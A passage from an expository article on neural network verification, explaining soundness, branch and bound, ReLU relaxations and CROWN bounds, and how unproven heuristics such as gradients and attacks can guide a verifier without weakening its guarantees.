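# Unverified heuristics inside sound verification of machine learning systems

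## Neural network verification and the need for heuristics

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a stated set. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes on examples until the outputs are mostly right. Testing the network on new examples gives an error rate, but it cannot rule out errors on inputs nobody tried. Even very accurate networks have inputs that cause errors. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) recounts that altering an image too slightly for a person to notice can change a network's decision.

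A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, combines calculations that have been proved correct with decisions about where to look next. It makes those decisions using heuristics, which are rules, scores or learned models that come with no proof that their choices are good.

### The question a verifier answers

What the verifier has to prove is a specification, which consists of a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. With f for the network, P for membership of the input set and Q for the output condition, the question is whether

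for every x, P(x) implies Q(f(x)).

An input that satisfies P while its output breaks Q is a counterexample, and one counterexample refutes the specification.

A network that reads handwritten digits might take a grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels, given as 784 numbers between 0 and 1, and output ten scores, one per digit. Its answer is the digit with the highest score. If the network correctly reads a certain picture as a 7, it is robust around that picture when small changes to the pixels do not change the answer. The input set then contains every picture in which each pixel differs from the original by at most some small amount ε, and the output condition requires the score for 7 to exceed the other nine. There are too many of these pictures to check one at a time. If pixels come in 256 grey levels and each may move by two levels either way, there are up to 5^784 pictures, or about 10^548.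 Most verifiers treat pixels as real numbers, which makes the set infinite.

The condition on the ten scores can be reduced to one number, the margin m(x), which is the score for 7 minus the highest of the nine rival scores. The margin is positive exactly when the score for 7 beats all the others, so the specification holds exactly when m stays positive over the whole input set. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) shows that any "and/or" combination of linear inequalities on the outputs can be rewritten in the same way, by adding a few layers to the end of the network so that the margin is its only output.

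Specifications can also apply to networks that do not process images. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, using five measurements such as distance and speed. One specification forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

### Holds, violated, unknown

A verifier returns one of three answers: the specification holds, the specification is violated, or unknown. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, penalises a wrong answer much more heavily than an "unknown". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a correct "holds" or "violated" earned ten points, an "unknown" or a timeout earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150. A "violated" must come with a counterexample,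 which the organisers run through the network themselves. The rules require no such evidence for a "holds", so its correctness depends on the verifier's reasoning and code.

This is why soundness matters so much. A verifier is sound if it never reports that a specification holds when it does not. It is complete if it settles every question of its kind, given enough time. A program that returned "unknown" every time would be sound without being complete. A program that returned "holds" every time would settle every question, and so be complete, without being sound. (Usage varies: Bunel and colleagues sort algorithms into unsound, incomplete and complete, so in their vocabulary a complete algorithm is also a sound one.)

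Two entrants in the 2026 competition illustrate the distinction. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, is sound but incomplete. It searches briefly for a counterexample, then tries once to prove the specification from calculated bounds, and returns "unknown" if both fail. SobolBox samples the network at many points, improves the most promising ones by optimisation, and treats the extreme outputs it has seen as the true extremes. If no output within those extremes would violate the specification, it returns "holds", even though an input it didn't sample might violate it. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox returned 204 of them in the competition's main track, and the organisers counted only two incorrect results or missing counterexamples against it. That low error count is useful evidence about one set of benchmarks, but it doesn't make the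 method sound.

### Why the cases multiply

Each neuron in a network computes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result. Much of the verification literature concerns one such function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise, and it is linear in either state. If the state of every ReLU is fixed, the whole network is linear, so finding the smallest margin is a linear program, which means minimising a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Computers can solve linear programs efficiently even at large sizes.

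Verification is difficult because the neurons' states can change from one input to another. A verifier can often show that a neuron's input is positive throughout the input set, or negative throughout, which fixes the neuron's state. A neuron whose input may be positive or negative is unstable. Each unstable neuron has two possible states, so n of them give up to 2^n combinations. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, and 2^300 has 91 digits.

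Some combinations of neuron states may be impossible, as a toy example from Bunel and colleagues shows. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2. One ReLU receives x₁ + x₂, the other receives −(x₁ + x₂), and the output y is minus the sum of their outputs. The specification is y > −5. Both neurons are unstable because x₁ + x₂ ranges from −4 to 4, which gives up to four combinations of active and inactive states. But the two neurons are never active together, so y equals −|x₁ + x₂|. This is never below −4, so the specification holds with a margin of at least 1.

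Almost certainly, no algorithm can always find such shortcuts. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that the verification problem is NP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short hint that lets a computer confirm it quickly. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP also translates into it. No known algorithm for an NP-complete problem has a running time guaranteed to grow only polynomially with the size of the question, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

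The yes-or-no problem here is whether a counterexample exists. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the original proof by Katz and colleagues. That proof used the counterexample itself as the hint, but a counterexample is a list of real numbers, and Katz and colleagues gave no argument that it could be written in reasonable space. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on/off pattern of the ReLUs as the hint. Given the pattern, a linear program can check whether a counterexample with that pattern exists.

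The other half of the proof turns 3SAT, a logic problem, into a network. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, small groups of ReLUs compute "not" and "or", and the output counts the satisfied clauses. The network must also rule out inputs like 0.4, which are neither true nor false. The gadget in the original proof let such values through. The repaired gadget computes |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1, and the output condition requires it to be zero. A fast and exact verifier could therefore solve 3SAT quickly. The problem remains hard even for networks with one layer and a single output.

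A "violated" answer thus always has a short justification, though someone has to find it. Nobody knows how to justify "holds" briefly in every case. The obvious justification lists all the combinations and gives a reason for dismissing each.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved that unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP efficiently, no sound and complete verifier can run in polynomial expected time for every starting network, even after random noise of a fixed small size is added to every weight. Under this assumption, the hardness does not depend on exact coincidences among the weights. Restricting the number of layers and inputs does not help much either. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that for some basic verification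 problems, plain enumeration, which takes time exponential in the number of inputs, is essentially the best possible method under a standard conjecture about 3SAT. Both results concern the worst case. Soltanalian states that the theorem does not show typical trained networks to be hard, and Katz and colleagues found in their experiments that the search could ignore many of the ReLUs. Which ReLUs it can ignore varies between verification questions, and no theorem identifies them in advance.

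### Relaxation and branch and bound

Verifiers avoid checking most of the combinations separately by reasoning about many at once. For example, the graph of a ReLU whose input lies between −4 and 4 is flat along the axis from −4 to 0, then climbs at 45 degrees to a height of 4. A straight line joining the two ends of this graph forms a triangle with it. A relaxation replaces the graph with the whole triangle, or a similar region with straight sides, treating the neuron as if it could return any value inside that region. The relaxed network allows every behavior of the real network, along with some that the real network can't produce. But its constraints are all linear, so computing a lower bound on its margin takes little computation.

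That bound can be too low but never too high, so if it is positive, the network's margin is positive too. A bound of zero or below is inconclusive, because the relaxation may contain a spurious counterexample, an input that violates the specification in the relaxation but not in the network.

In the toy network, a very crude relaxation would keep only the range of each neuron. Each ReLU returns a value between 0 and 4, so the relaxation allows y to be as low as −8, and the proof of y > −5 fails. To reach −8, both neurons would have to return 4 at once, which no real input produces. The triangle relaxation excludes this case because the upper edges of the two triangles slope in opposite directions and together limit the sum of the two outputs to 4. So y is at least −4, and the proof succeeds without any case analysis. In larger networks the errors accumulate from layer to layer, and even good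 relaxations often fail to settle whether the property holds.

The standard remedy is branch and bound, which splits the question into cases where the relaxation is tighter and continues until every case is settled. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) describes the loop roughly as follows, starting from a list that holds only the original question.

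1. Bound: take a case from the list and compute a lower bound on its margin from a relaxation. *There is a free choice here of relaxation, provided that it includes everything the network can do in that case.*
2. Discard: if the lower bound is positive, drop the case, because it contains no counterexample. *There is no choice here.*
3. Look for a counterexample: pick an input in the case and run it through the real network. If the margin is zero or negative, stop and return "violated". *The choice of input is free. Any method of guessing will do.*
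4. Split: otherwise divide the case in two, either by fixing an unstable neuron as active in one half and inactive in the other, or by cutting the range of one input. *The choice of neuron or input is free, but the two halves must together cover the whole case.*
5. Repeat: put both halves on the list and go back to step 1. When the list is empty, return "holds". If time runs out first, return "unknown". *The order in which to take the cases is free.*

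On the toy network with the crude relaxation, the loop needs one split. If the first ReLU is active, x₁ + x₂ is at least 0, so the second ReLU receives a zero or negative input and returns 0, and y is at least −4. The inactive case is symmetric. A method that bounds each neuron in isolation would miss the split's effect on the second ReLU and would get −8 again in the active case. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) warn of this weakness in fast bounding methods in *Closing the Loop*, and the leading verifiers have extra machinery that carries the constraint from each split into the bounds. If the bounding method uses those constraints fully, splitting on neurons must end, because once every unstable neuron has a fixed state, the network is linear in that case and the bound is exact.

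How long this takes depends heavily on the free choices. A lucky split can settle both halves at once, while a useless one leaves two cases as hard as the original. Twenty rounds of useless splits, each applied to every open case, turn one question into about a million. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) points out that a rule for choosing splits has to be fast as well as good, because the verifier applies it at every split.

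The competition results give a rough idea of what the loop adds. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines bounds from linear relaxations with branch and bound, settled 3,164 of them, finding 1,182 violations and proving 1,982 specifications. SuperSimple, which never splits, found 1,007 violations but proved only 544 specifications. A simple search therefore comes close to the state of the art at finding counterexamples but falls far behind at proving that none exist. The gap is not due to splitting alone, since SuperSimple had results on fewer benchmarks (17 against 24) and the winner also uses more refined bounds.

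Even the best tool, α,β-CROWN, still runs out of time on some problems. In an experiment that led to one of the 2026 benchmarks, it had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness questions about image classifiers. It timed out on 2,994 of them, about one in twenty, and for one of the six networks it timed out on one in seven.

### Gradients, saliency, attacks and fuzzing

Most of the heuristics that verifiers use to make the free choices start from the gradient. The gradient of a function at a point is a list with one number for each input, which is the rate at which the output changes when only that input changes slightly. Computing the gradient of a network takes little computation because a single backward pass through the layers yields the whole list.

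A saliency score uses the gradient to rank inputs by influence. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), which popularised the idea for image classifiers, scores each pixel by the size of the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel. *SmoothGrad* (2017) describes raw gradient maps as visually noisy and calls their match with the regions a person would pick out "rough at best". Verifiers also use similar scores for neurons inside the network. Bunel and colleagues mention two earlier tools that use gradients to choose their splits: ReluVal, which splits on inputs, and Neurify, which splits on ReLUs.

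A gradient describes a network's behavior only near one point, whereas a specification covers a region. At the input (−1, −1), the first ReLU of the toy network is inactive and small changes to the input leave its output at zero, so its gradient is zero. This suggests that the neuron is irrelevant, but at (1, 1) it determines the whole output.

An attack searches for counterexamples, usually by following gradients. The simplest version takes one step, moving every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the network's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, takes many smaller steps. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes how PGD starts from a picture inside the allowed region, then repeatedly computes the gradient, moves each pixel a little in the harmful direction, and pulls any pixel that has left the region back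 to its edge. The attack is then run again from other random starting points. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which established PGD as a test of robustness, reports experiments with 100,000 random starts for a single picture.

A successful attack proves that a counterexample exists, since anyone can run the input through the network and check the result, but a failed attack does not prove that none exists. However many starting points the attack uses, its search follows local slopes and may never enter the small region where a counterexample lies. Li and colleagues point out that a verifier therefore cannot discard a case merely because an attack found no counterexample.

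Fuzzing comes from software security and needs no gradient. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines it as repeatedly running a program on generated inputs, which may be malformed. The tester watches for crashes or other forbidden behaviour. With a neural network, a fuzzer typically alters existing inputs at random or by some rule, runs the network on them and checks each output against the specification. ACT, an entrant in the 2026 competition, offers this kind of fuzzing alongside branch and bound, and runs many altered inputs in parallel.

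## When a guarantee survives an untrusted guide

A verifier can use gradients, saliency scores, attacks and fuzzers throughout and still guarantee its answers, as long as these heuristics influence only choices that cannot make an answer wrong. The proof for branch and bound is short.

### Why bad choices do not make the answer wrong

The argument has three premises.

1. The cases cover the whole region. Whenever the verifier splits a case, every input in it belongs to at least one of the two halves.
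2. Each discarded case has a valid bound. The verifier drops a case only when its lower bound on the margin is positive, and no input in the case has a margin below that bound.
3. Each reported counterexample is real. Before returning "violated", the verifier checks that the input lies in the original region and runs it through the network itself.

Suppose the verifier has returned "holds", but the region contains a counterexample x. At the start, x was in the only case on the list. Each time the verifier split a case containing x, at least one of the halves also contained x. The list is now empty, so the verifier must have discarded a case containing x. It discarded that case because the lower bound on the margin was positive. The bound was valid, so the margin at x is also positive. But the margin at a counterexample is zero or negative, so no such x exists. This argument uses only the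 first two premises; the third is needed for the answer "violated".

No step of the soundness argument depends on how the verifier chose the neuron to split, the order of the cases or the inputs it tried. The argument would still hold if the heuristic picked neurons at random, or if an opponent had designed it to waste as much time as possible.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, treat this as obvious: branch and bound is sound as long as the bounding method is. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, spells it out as a set of contracts between the parts of a verifier. The splitting code must preserve coverage, the bounding code must never exclude a real behaviour of the network, and beyond that each part may work in any way. Gokavarapu's contract for splitting also forbids the halves to overlap, which is more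 than soundness needs. An input that lands in both halves costs some repeated work and nothing else. (In the paper's own worked example, the halves [0, ½] and [½, 1] share a point.)

If any one of the premises fails, the verifier can give a wrong answer. Suppose each input to the earlier toy network, whose output is y = −|x₁ + x₂|, now lies between −2 and 1, and the specification is y > −3. This specification is false, because the input (−2, −2) gives −4.

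- If the verifier splits on the first ReLU and a bug loses the inactive half, only the active half remains. There x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so y is at least −2. The verifier discards this half, finds its list empty and returns "holds".
- If the verifier uses a guess in place of a bound, it can go wrong without splitting at all. Suppose it runs the network on (1, 1), (0, 0) and (−1, −1) and treats the lowest output, −2, as the lowest possible. It then discards the whole region. SobolBox, the competition entrant that extrapolates from sampled outputs, makes a more careful version of the same inference.
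- If the verifier reports candidates without running them, it can reject a true specification. With the original inputs and the original specification y > −5, the crude relaxation allows an output of −8, which the network never produces.

The argument also assumes that the heuristic returns only a choice, such as the index of a neuron, and that other code builds both halves from that choice. If a learned model wrote the two halves itself as lists of constraints, something would have to check that together they cover the whole case.

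### Why completeness asks more of the heuristic

A sound verifier may still never produce an answer. A heuristic can cause this by never making a split that the proof needs, or by never returning to some open case.

For example, a network might have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, and two ReLUs that both receive x₂. The margin is 1 plus the first ReLU's output minus the second's, which is always 1 because the two outputs are equal. A method that bounds each neuron separately must allow for a first output of 0 and a second output of 2, which gives a lower bound of −1. If the heuristic always halves the range of x₁, this bound never changes and the verifier runs forever. If it halves the range of x₂ instead, the verifier finishes once the pieces are narrow enough.

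Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, turn this observation into a theorem. Their verifier splits the input space into cases and bounds the probability that a network behaves in a certain way. They prove that it is complete if the bounds on the output converge to the true values as a case shrinks to a point, and if the heuristics are fair. Fairness means that the splitting rule eventually narrows every input that still has a range, and the selection rule eventually takes up every case with a positive probability. A fair heuristic can still delay a split or a case for any finite number of steps. The theorem also excludes exact ties, such as a probability equal to the required threshold, because bounds that only approach a value may never show whether it meets the threshold.

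Always splitting the input with the widest range is fair. The rule that worked best in practice quickly estimates how much each possible split would improve the bounds and chooses the split with the highest estimate, but it does not meet the theorem's condition. Boetius and colleagues fix this by splitting the widest range at every k-th level of the search, and report that the modified rule performs about as well. Their main experiments used the original rule, so the theorem did not guarantee that the runs would end, though the results are sound.

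A verifier that splits on ReLUs eventually runs out of neurons to split, but Xu and colleagues prove that this does not guarantee completeness with some fast bounding methods. Earlier work had often assumed that it did.

A verifier that splits neurons into active and inactive cases can get stuck on a case whose conditions contradict each other. Suppose a network has one input x between −2 and 2 and two ReLU neurons, the first receiving x and the second x − 1. The margin is ½ plus the first neuron's output minus the second's, which is never below ½. The case where the first neuron is inactive and the second is active requires x to be both at most 0 and at least 1, so it contains no inputs. A bounding method that fixes the two states but ignores these conditions calculates the margin as ½ − (x − 1), which falls to −½ at x = 2. The verifier then cannot discard the case, has no neuron left to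 split, and cannot find a counterexample because none exists.

A linear program keeps all the conditions together and detects the contradiction, but it is slow. Xu and colleagues therefore use the fast method until the list of open cases reaches a set length (12,000 in their experiments), then switch to linear programming. The fast method was sound on its own, but it could not finish.

Even a complete verifier, if its heuristic is fair but poor, can run out of time on every question of interest.

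### Four roles for a heuristic

The argument for branch and bound extends to other tools. What matters is the part of the process that a heuristic's output can change.

Some heuristics, such as rules for choosing splits and cases, only determine what the verifier does next. The verifier must still complete every step the proof requires before it can return "holds".

Other heuristics propose an object, such as a possible counterexample or a complete proof, and a separate procedure checks it and rejects it if it is invalid. Sometimes the check is unnecessary because every permitted proposal is valid. For example, Xu and colleagues use relaxations with an adjustable slope for each unstable neuron. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a correct bound, so they use gradient descent to search for slopes that give a tight one.

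A heuristic can also narrow what the tool examines. The result may still be a proof, but it covers only what the heuristic left in. This is easy to overlook because the solver's output looks the same whether or not the heuristic left anything out beforehand.

Finally, a heuristic can decide what the verifier accepts. If a high score is enough to discard a case or approve a proof without a sound check, the answer is only as reliable as the score.

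| What the heuristic does | Example | Effect of a bad heuristic | What remains guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders the work | Choosing the next neuron to split | The search takes longer or times out | The full specification, if the answer is "holds" |
| Proposes an object that is then checked | An attack suggests a counterexample | The check rejects the proposal | Every answer that passes the check |
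| Narrows what is examined | Only some neurons go into the solver | The part left out may contain the error | A statement about the part examined |
| Decides acceptance | A high score closes a case | The tool returns a wrong "holds" | Nothing beyond the reliability of the score |

One heuristic can play several of these roles. A gradient score can rank neurons for splitting without affecting the guarantee, but using it to delete the low-ranked neurons from the problem can invalidate the guarantee.

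### Borderline cases

*Scaling Symbolic Methods using Gradients for Neural Model Explanation* (Sahoo, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2020) combines gradients with an exact SMT solver in a way that looks like guided verification. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a list of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true at once. The paper aims to explain why a network classified an image as it did by finding the smallest set of pixels that accounts for the decision.

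They first gave the solver the whole problem, which was to find the smallest set of pixels that keeps the network's answer the same when all other pixels are set to zero. The solver could not handle larger networks, and even for a digit classifier with a single hidden layer of 32 neurons, it succeeded on only 41 of 100 images. (The paper's appendix gives 34 of 100, with a limit of an hour per image.)

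To make the problem smaller, the SMUG method leaves out the deeper layers and keeps only the first-layer neurons that score highest under integrated gradients, a technique that adds up gradients along a straight path from an all-zero input to the real one. For photographs from the ImageNet collection, it keeps 3,000 neurons. The solver then looks for the smallest set of pixels that keeps all the selected neurons active. It keeps or removes pixels in four-by-four blocks to save time.

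The solver finds an exact solution to the reduced problem, proving that no smaller set of blocks keeps these 3,000 neurons active. It does not prove that the network would still give the same answer on the masked image, because the reduced problem leaves out the layers that produce the answer. Only the gradient score links the selected neurons to the decision. Sahoo and colleagues support this link with measurements. On 3,304 images, SMUG's masks covered 17.7% of the picture on average, and SMUG matched or beat the other practical methods on a standard score for 40.9% of the images, the highest share of any method. These measurements are good evidence that the explanations are useful, but they are not a proof.

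Running the masked image through the network would check the solver's output. If the network's answer stayed the same, the pixels would be sufficient, though perhaps not the fewest possible. Sahoo and colleagues avoid this check because a mostly blank image is unlike anything the network saw in training, and they do not trust the network's output on such an image as a basis for an explanation.

Leaving conditions out of a problem makes more candidates acceptable. This is safe when the goal is to prove that no candidate exists, because if no counterexample satisfies some of the network's constraints, then none satisfies all of them. It is unsafe when the goal is to produce a candidate, because a set of pixels that satisfies some of the conditions may fail the rest. SMUG's minimum is still a lower bound on the number of pixels needed to keep more neurons active, but not on the number needed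 to preserve the network's decision, which is a different condition.

Gokavarapu uses this asymmetry to let a verifier describe a few of the unstable neurons exactly and keep the relaxation for the others without losing soundness. Every real behaviour of the network still fits this description, so if the solver finds no counterexample, none exists, however the verifier picked the neurons. If the solver finds one, the verifier runs the input through the network. If the counterexample is spurious, the verifier adds to the exact set at least one neuron whose relaxed value was impossible. Here the selection affects only the order of the work, because the unselected neurons stay in the problem in a looser form.

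A tool that treats a region as safe above a confidence threshold is a clearer case, because the threshold decides acceptance. VERAPAK, an entrant in the 2022 competition, offers "assuming safety after a certain threshold" as an option, according to the tool's description in Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, though the competition version used a different option. Suppose a score is right 99.9% of the time when it marks a case as safe, its errors are independent, and the tool closes 1,000 cases with it. The chance that all 1,000 are safe is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Using the same score only to choose which case to bound next would not carry this risk.

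The hardest of these cases to classify is a heuristic that chooses which specifications a verifier attempts. Each "holds" result is as sound as before, but together the results support a weaker conclusion about the system as a whole. One benchmark in the 2022 competition tested large image classifiers. It included an image only if the network classified it correctly, a strong attack failed to change that classification, and a simple verifier could not prove it robust. For the smallest network, about 38% of images survived the attack and the simple verifier could prove 20%, so the benchmark drew on the remaining 18% or so. This was a sensible way to get difficult questions, but the share of them that a tool proves does not estimate how often the network is robust. A developer who attempted only the easy images could report a 100% success rate, and every proof would be correct.

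### Testing and statistical guarantees

Testing uses many of the same heuristics. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes testing as searching for bugs by running or simulating a system, and verification as proving a property of a mathematical description of the system. Branch and bound may run far fewer inputs than testing does, but its bounds apply to every input in a discarded case.

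Testing can still do well when many specifications are false. CGDTest, a tool that only runs a gradient attack, finished fifth of eleven in the 2022 competition.

Unlike ordinary testing, a statistical guarantee extends to untried inputs, with a stated risk of error. If 3,000 inputs drawn independently at random from some distribution produce no violation, one can say with 95% confidence that violations make up less than about 0.1% of that distribution, because a violation rate of 0.1% would produce 3,000 clean results in a row only about 5% of the time. The guarantee does not rule out violations, and it does not cover inputs chosen by an attacker, who does not draw them at random from that distribution.

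An untrusted guide is also much more dangerous here because the calculation requires random draws. If a gradient or a learned model chooses the inputs instead, the 5% figure is meaningless unless the analyst knows exactly how that changed the odds and corrects for it. Branch and bound needs no such correction because its guarantee doesn't depend on how the inputs were chosen.

A guarantee about a probability is easily confused with a guarantee that holds only with some probability. Boetius and colleagues distinguish sound methods from "probably sound" ones, whose proofs are valid only with a certain predefined probability. Their own verifier is sound, and it computes bounds on a probability by adding up the probability of all the cases it has settled. If cases proved safe account for 90% of the distribution and cases proved unsafe for 4%, the chance of unsafe behaviour lies between 4% and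 10%, whatever happens in the unsettled 6%. Given the distribution, these bounds are certain at every point in the search. Choosing better cases to examine narrows the range sooner but does not affect whether the bounds are valid.

### Where the idea comes from

Separating an untrusted search from a trusted check is a much older idea than neural network verification. In the early 1970s, Robin Milner and collaborators at Stanford and Edinburgh developed LCF (Logic for Computable Functions), a program that helps people construct formal proofs. Users wanted to automate parts of their proofs with small programs called tactics, but a faulty tactic could have made the whole system unreliable.

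LCF prevented this with ML, a programming language designed for the purpose. Every value in ML has a type, such as "number" or "list", and LCF added the type "theorem". Only the rules of the logic can create a value of this type. For example, one rule takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". A tactic can apply the rules in any order, and it may fail or run forever, but ML rejects any program that tries to create a theorem another way. The trusted base, meaning everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold, consists of the rules and the language that enforces them, however many tactics people write. Later provers such as HOL follow the same design, so they can accept proofs found by an untrusted search, including an AI system's.

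In LCF, the search and the rules run on the same computer. Necula and Lee separated them in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), where an operating system's kernel, the central program that controls the machine, receives a program from an untrusted source. The kernel publishes a safety policy, and the program's supplier must attach a formal proof that the program obeys it. The kernel checks the proof before running the program.

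In Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code*, the recipient of a program derives a logical formula from its instructions. This formula, the verification condition, implies that the program is safe. The recipient then checks that the attached proof proves exactly this formula. If an outsider alters the program, the formula changes, so the old proof will usually fail. If someone alters both the program and the proof and the check still succeeds, the altered program is also safe. Necula contrasts this with a cryptographic signature, which identifies a program's author but doesn't protect against the author's mistakes.

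In one part of the method, the supplier acts much like a heuristic that proposes something for checking. To reason about a loop, the recipient needs an invariant, a statement that is true each time the loop begins another round. Finding a good invariant can take ingenuity, but the supplier provides it, and the recipient does not need to know where it came from. The verification condition requires a proof that the invariant is true at the start, that each round preserves it and that it leads to the required result, so the proof cannot succeed if the invariant is wrong.

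The recipient still has to trust the checking program and the safety policy. In Necula's main example, a function adds up the integers in a list, and the policy requires it to read only permitted memory and to return an integer, so a function that returned the wrong sum would pass. Appel and Felty (1999) reduced what the recipient has to trust by having the supplier prove the rules about data types as lemmas from more basic principles. Earlier systems had built those rules into the logic.

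Neural network verifiers mostly rely on the same argument but lack a mechanism to enforce it. Many combine the heuristics, splitting and bounds in one large program, with nothing like the type system of the ML programming language to stop a mistake in one part from corrupting another. In *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, Komendantskaya (2025) proposes extending Necula's approach to programs that contain neural networks, with the verifier producing evidence for a separate checker. Komendantskaya argues that this is worthwhile only if the checker is much simpler than the verifier and there are strong guarantees that the checker's own code is correct.

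## Heuristics that propose the contents of a proof

In Necula's scheme, an untrusted supplier provides the loop invariant, which is part of the proof. Heuristics can similarly supply part of a neural network verifier's proof. The bound a verifier uses to discard a case contains adjustable numbers, at least one for most unstable neurons. Any heuristic may choose these numbers, as long as each stays within a permitted range.

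### Two lines around a ReLU

Suppose the verifier has already shown that an unstable neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. A cheaper relaxation than the triangle keeps the triangle's top side and puts a single line underneath:

a·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ a ≤ 1.

The upper line passes through (l, 0) and (u, u), and the lower line passes through the origin with slope a. When z is positive, ReLU(z) equals z, and a·z is no larger because a is at most 1. When z is negative, ReLU(z) is 0, and a·z is no larger because a is at least 0.

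Every slope from 0 to 1 therefore gives a correct lower line. No other slope does, because a slope above 1 puts the line above the graph for positive z, and a negative slope does the same for negative z. The line matches the ReLU exactly on negative inputs when a = 0 and on positive inputs when a = 1, and the best value of a in this range depends on the rest of the network.

### Passing the lines through the layers

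*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, which uses such lines to bound a whole network and also handles activation functions other than ReLU. The paper contrasts CROWN's certified bounds with CLEVER, an earlier score that only estimates a bound using the statistics of extreme values.

For a ReLU network, CROWN works backward from the output:

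1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLU outputs plus a constant.
2. Replace each unstable ReLU with one of its lines. If its weight in the sum is positive, use the lower line. If the weight is negative, use the upper line, because a larger output then makes the margin smaller.
3. Each neuron's input is itself a weighted sum of outputs from the layer before. Substitute that sum and collect the terms.
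4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.

The result is a linear function of the inputs that never exceeds the margin. Over a box of inputs, it reaches its minimum when each input with a positive coefficient is at its lowest value and each input with a negative coefficient is at its highest, so no search is needed.

The toy network from earlier computes y = −ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s), where s = x₁ + x₂ lies between −4 and 4. Both ReLUs have negative weights, so CROWN uses their upper lines, (s + 4)/2 and (−s + 4)/2. The terms in s cancel, which leaves y ≥ −4, the same bound that the full triangles gave.

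CROWN needs l and u for every unstable neuron before it can draw the lines. It computes them with the same procedure, treating each neuron's input in turn as the output of a smaller network. Loose limits in an early layer therefore loosen the lines in every later one.

A one-input example shows how much the slope matters. Take

m(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.1, for x between −1 and 1.

The true minimum is 0.1, at x = 0, so the specification m(x) > 0 holds. The ReLU has a positive weight, so CROWN replaces it with a·x and gets (a − 0.5)x + 0.1. Over the interval, the minimum of this line is

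0.1 − |a − 0.5|.

At a = 0 and at a = 1, the bound is −0.4 and the proof fails. At a = 0.5, the bound is 0.1, which is exact and proves the specification. Any slope strictly between 0.4 and 0.6 also proves it.

### Tuning the slopes

The original CROWN sets the slopes with a quick fixed rule. Xu and colleagues optimise them instead, in a method now known as α-CROWN. The software that computes gradients for training networks can also compute how the bound changes with each slope. The verifier moves every slope a little in the direction that raises the bound, resets any slope outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer end, and repeats.

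In the example, starting at a = 0 with steps of 0.1, the bound rises from −0.4 to 0 after four steps and to 0.1 after the fifth. If the verifier stops after three steps, it has the bound −0.1, which is true but useless. If an overly large step takes it to a = 0.9, it gets −0.3, which is also true. Even if the search stops early, overshoots or gets stuck, the verifier can still use the best bound it has computed.

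A misprint in the paper by Xu and colleagues illustrates the same point. Their formula for the lower bound takes a minimum over the slopes where it should take a maximum. A program that followed the formula literally would search for the worst permitted slopes and return −0.4 in the example, which is a valid lower bound but too loose to prove much.

Gradient ascent in α-CROWN can find a tighter bound than a linear program, even though the linear program finds the exact optimum of the triangle relaxation for fixed limits l and u. If the limits stay fixed, gradient ascent can at best tie. But a linear program must treat them as constants, because making them variables would introduce products of variables and make the problem nonlinear. In α-CROWN, the limits depend on slopes in earlier layers, so changing those slopes can shrink the triangles during the search. Xu and colleagues show a case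 where the tuned bound quickly becomes tighter than the one from a linear program built on the initial limits. They also report that α-CROWN can be ten to a hundred times as fast as the linear program, since its whole calculation runs on a graphics processor.

### What happens without the limit

The guarantee depends on keeping the slopes between 0 and 1. Take

m(x) = ReLU(x) − 1.5x + 1, for x between −1 and 4.

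This specification is false, because m(4) = 4 − 6 + 1 = −1. With slope a, the lower bound on the margin is the line (a − 1.5)x + 1. For any permitted slope, its minimum is at x = 4, where it equals 4a − 5. The best permitted slope is a = 1, which gives −1, so the verifier correctly fails to prove the specification.

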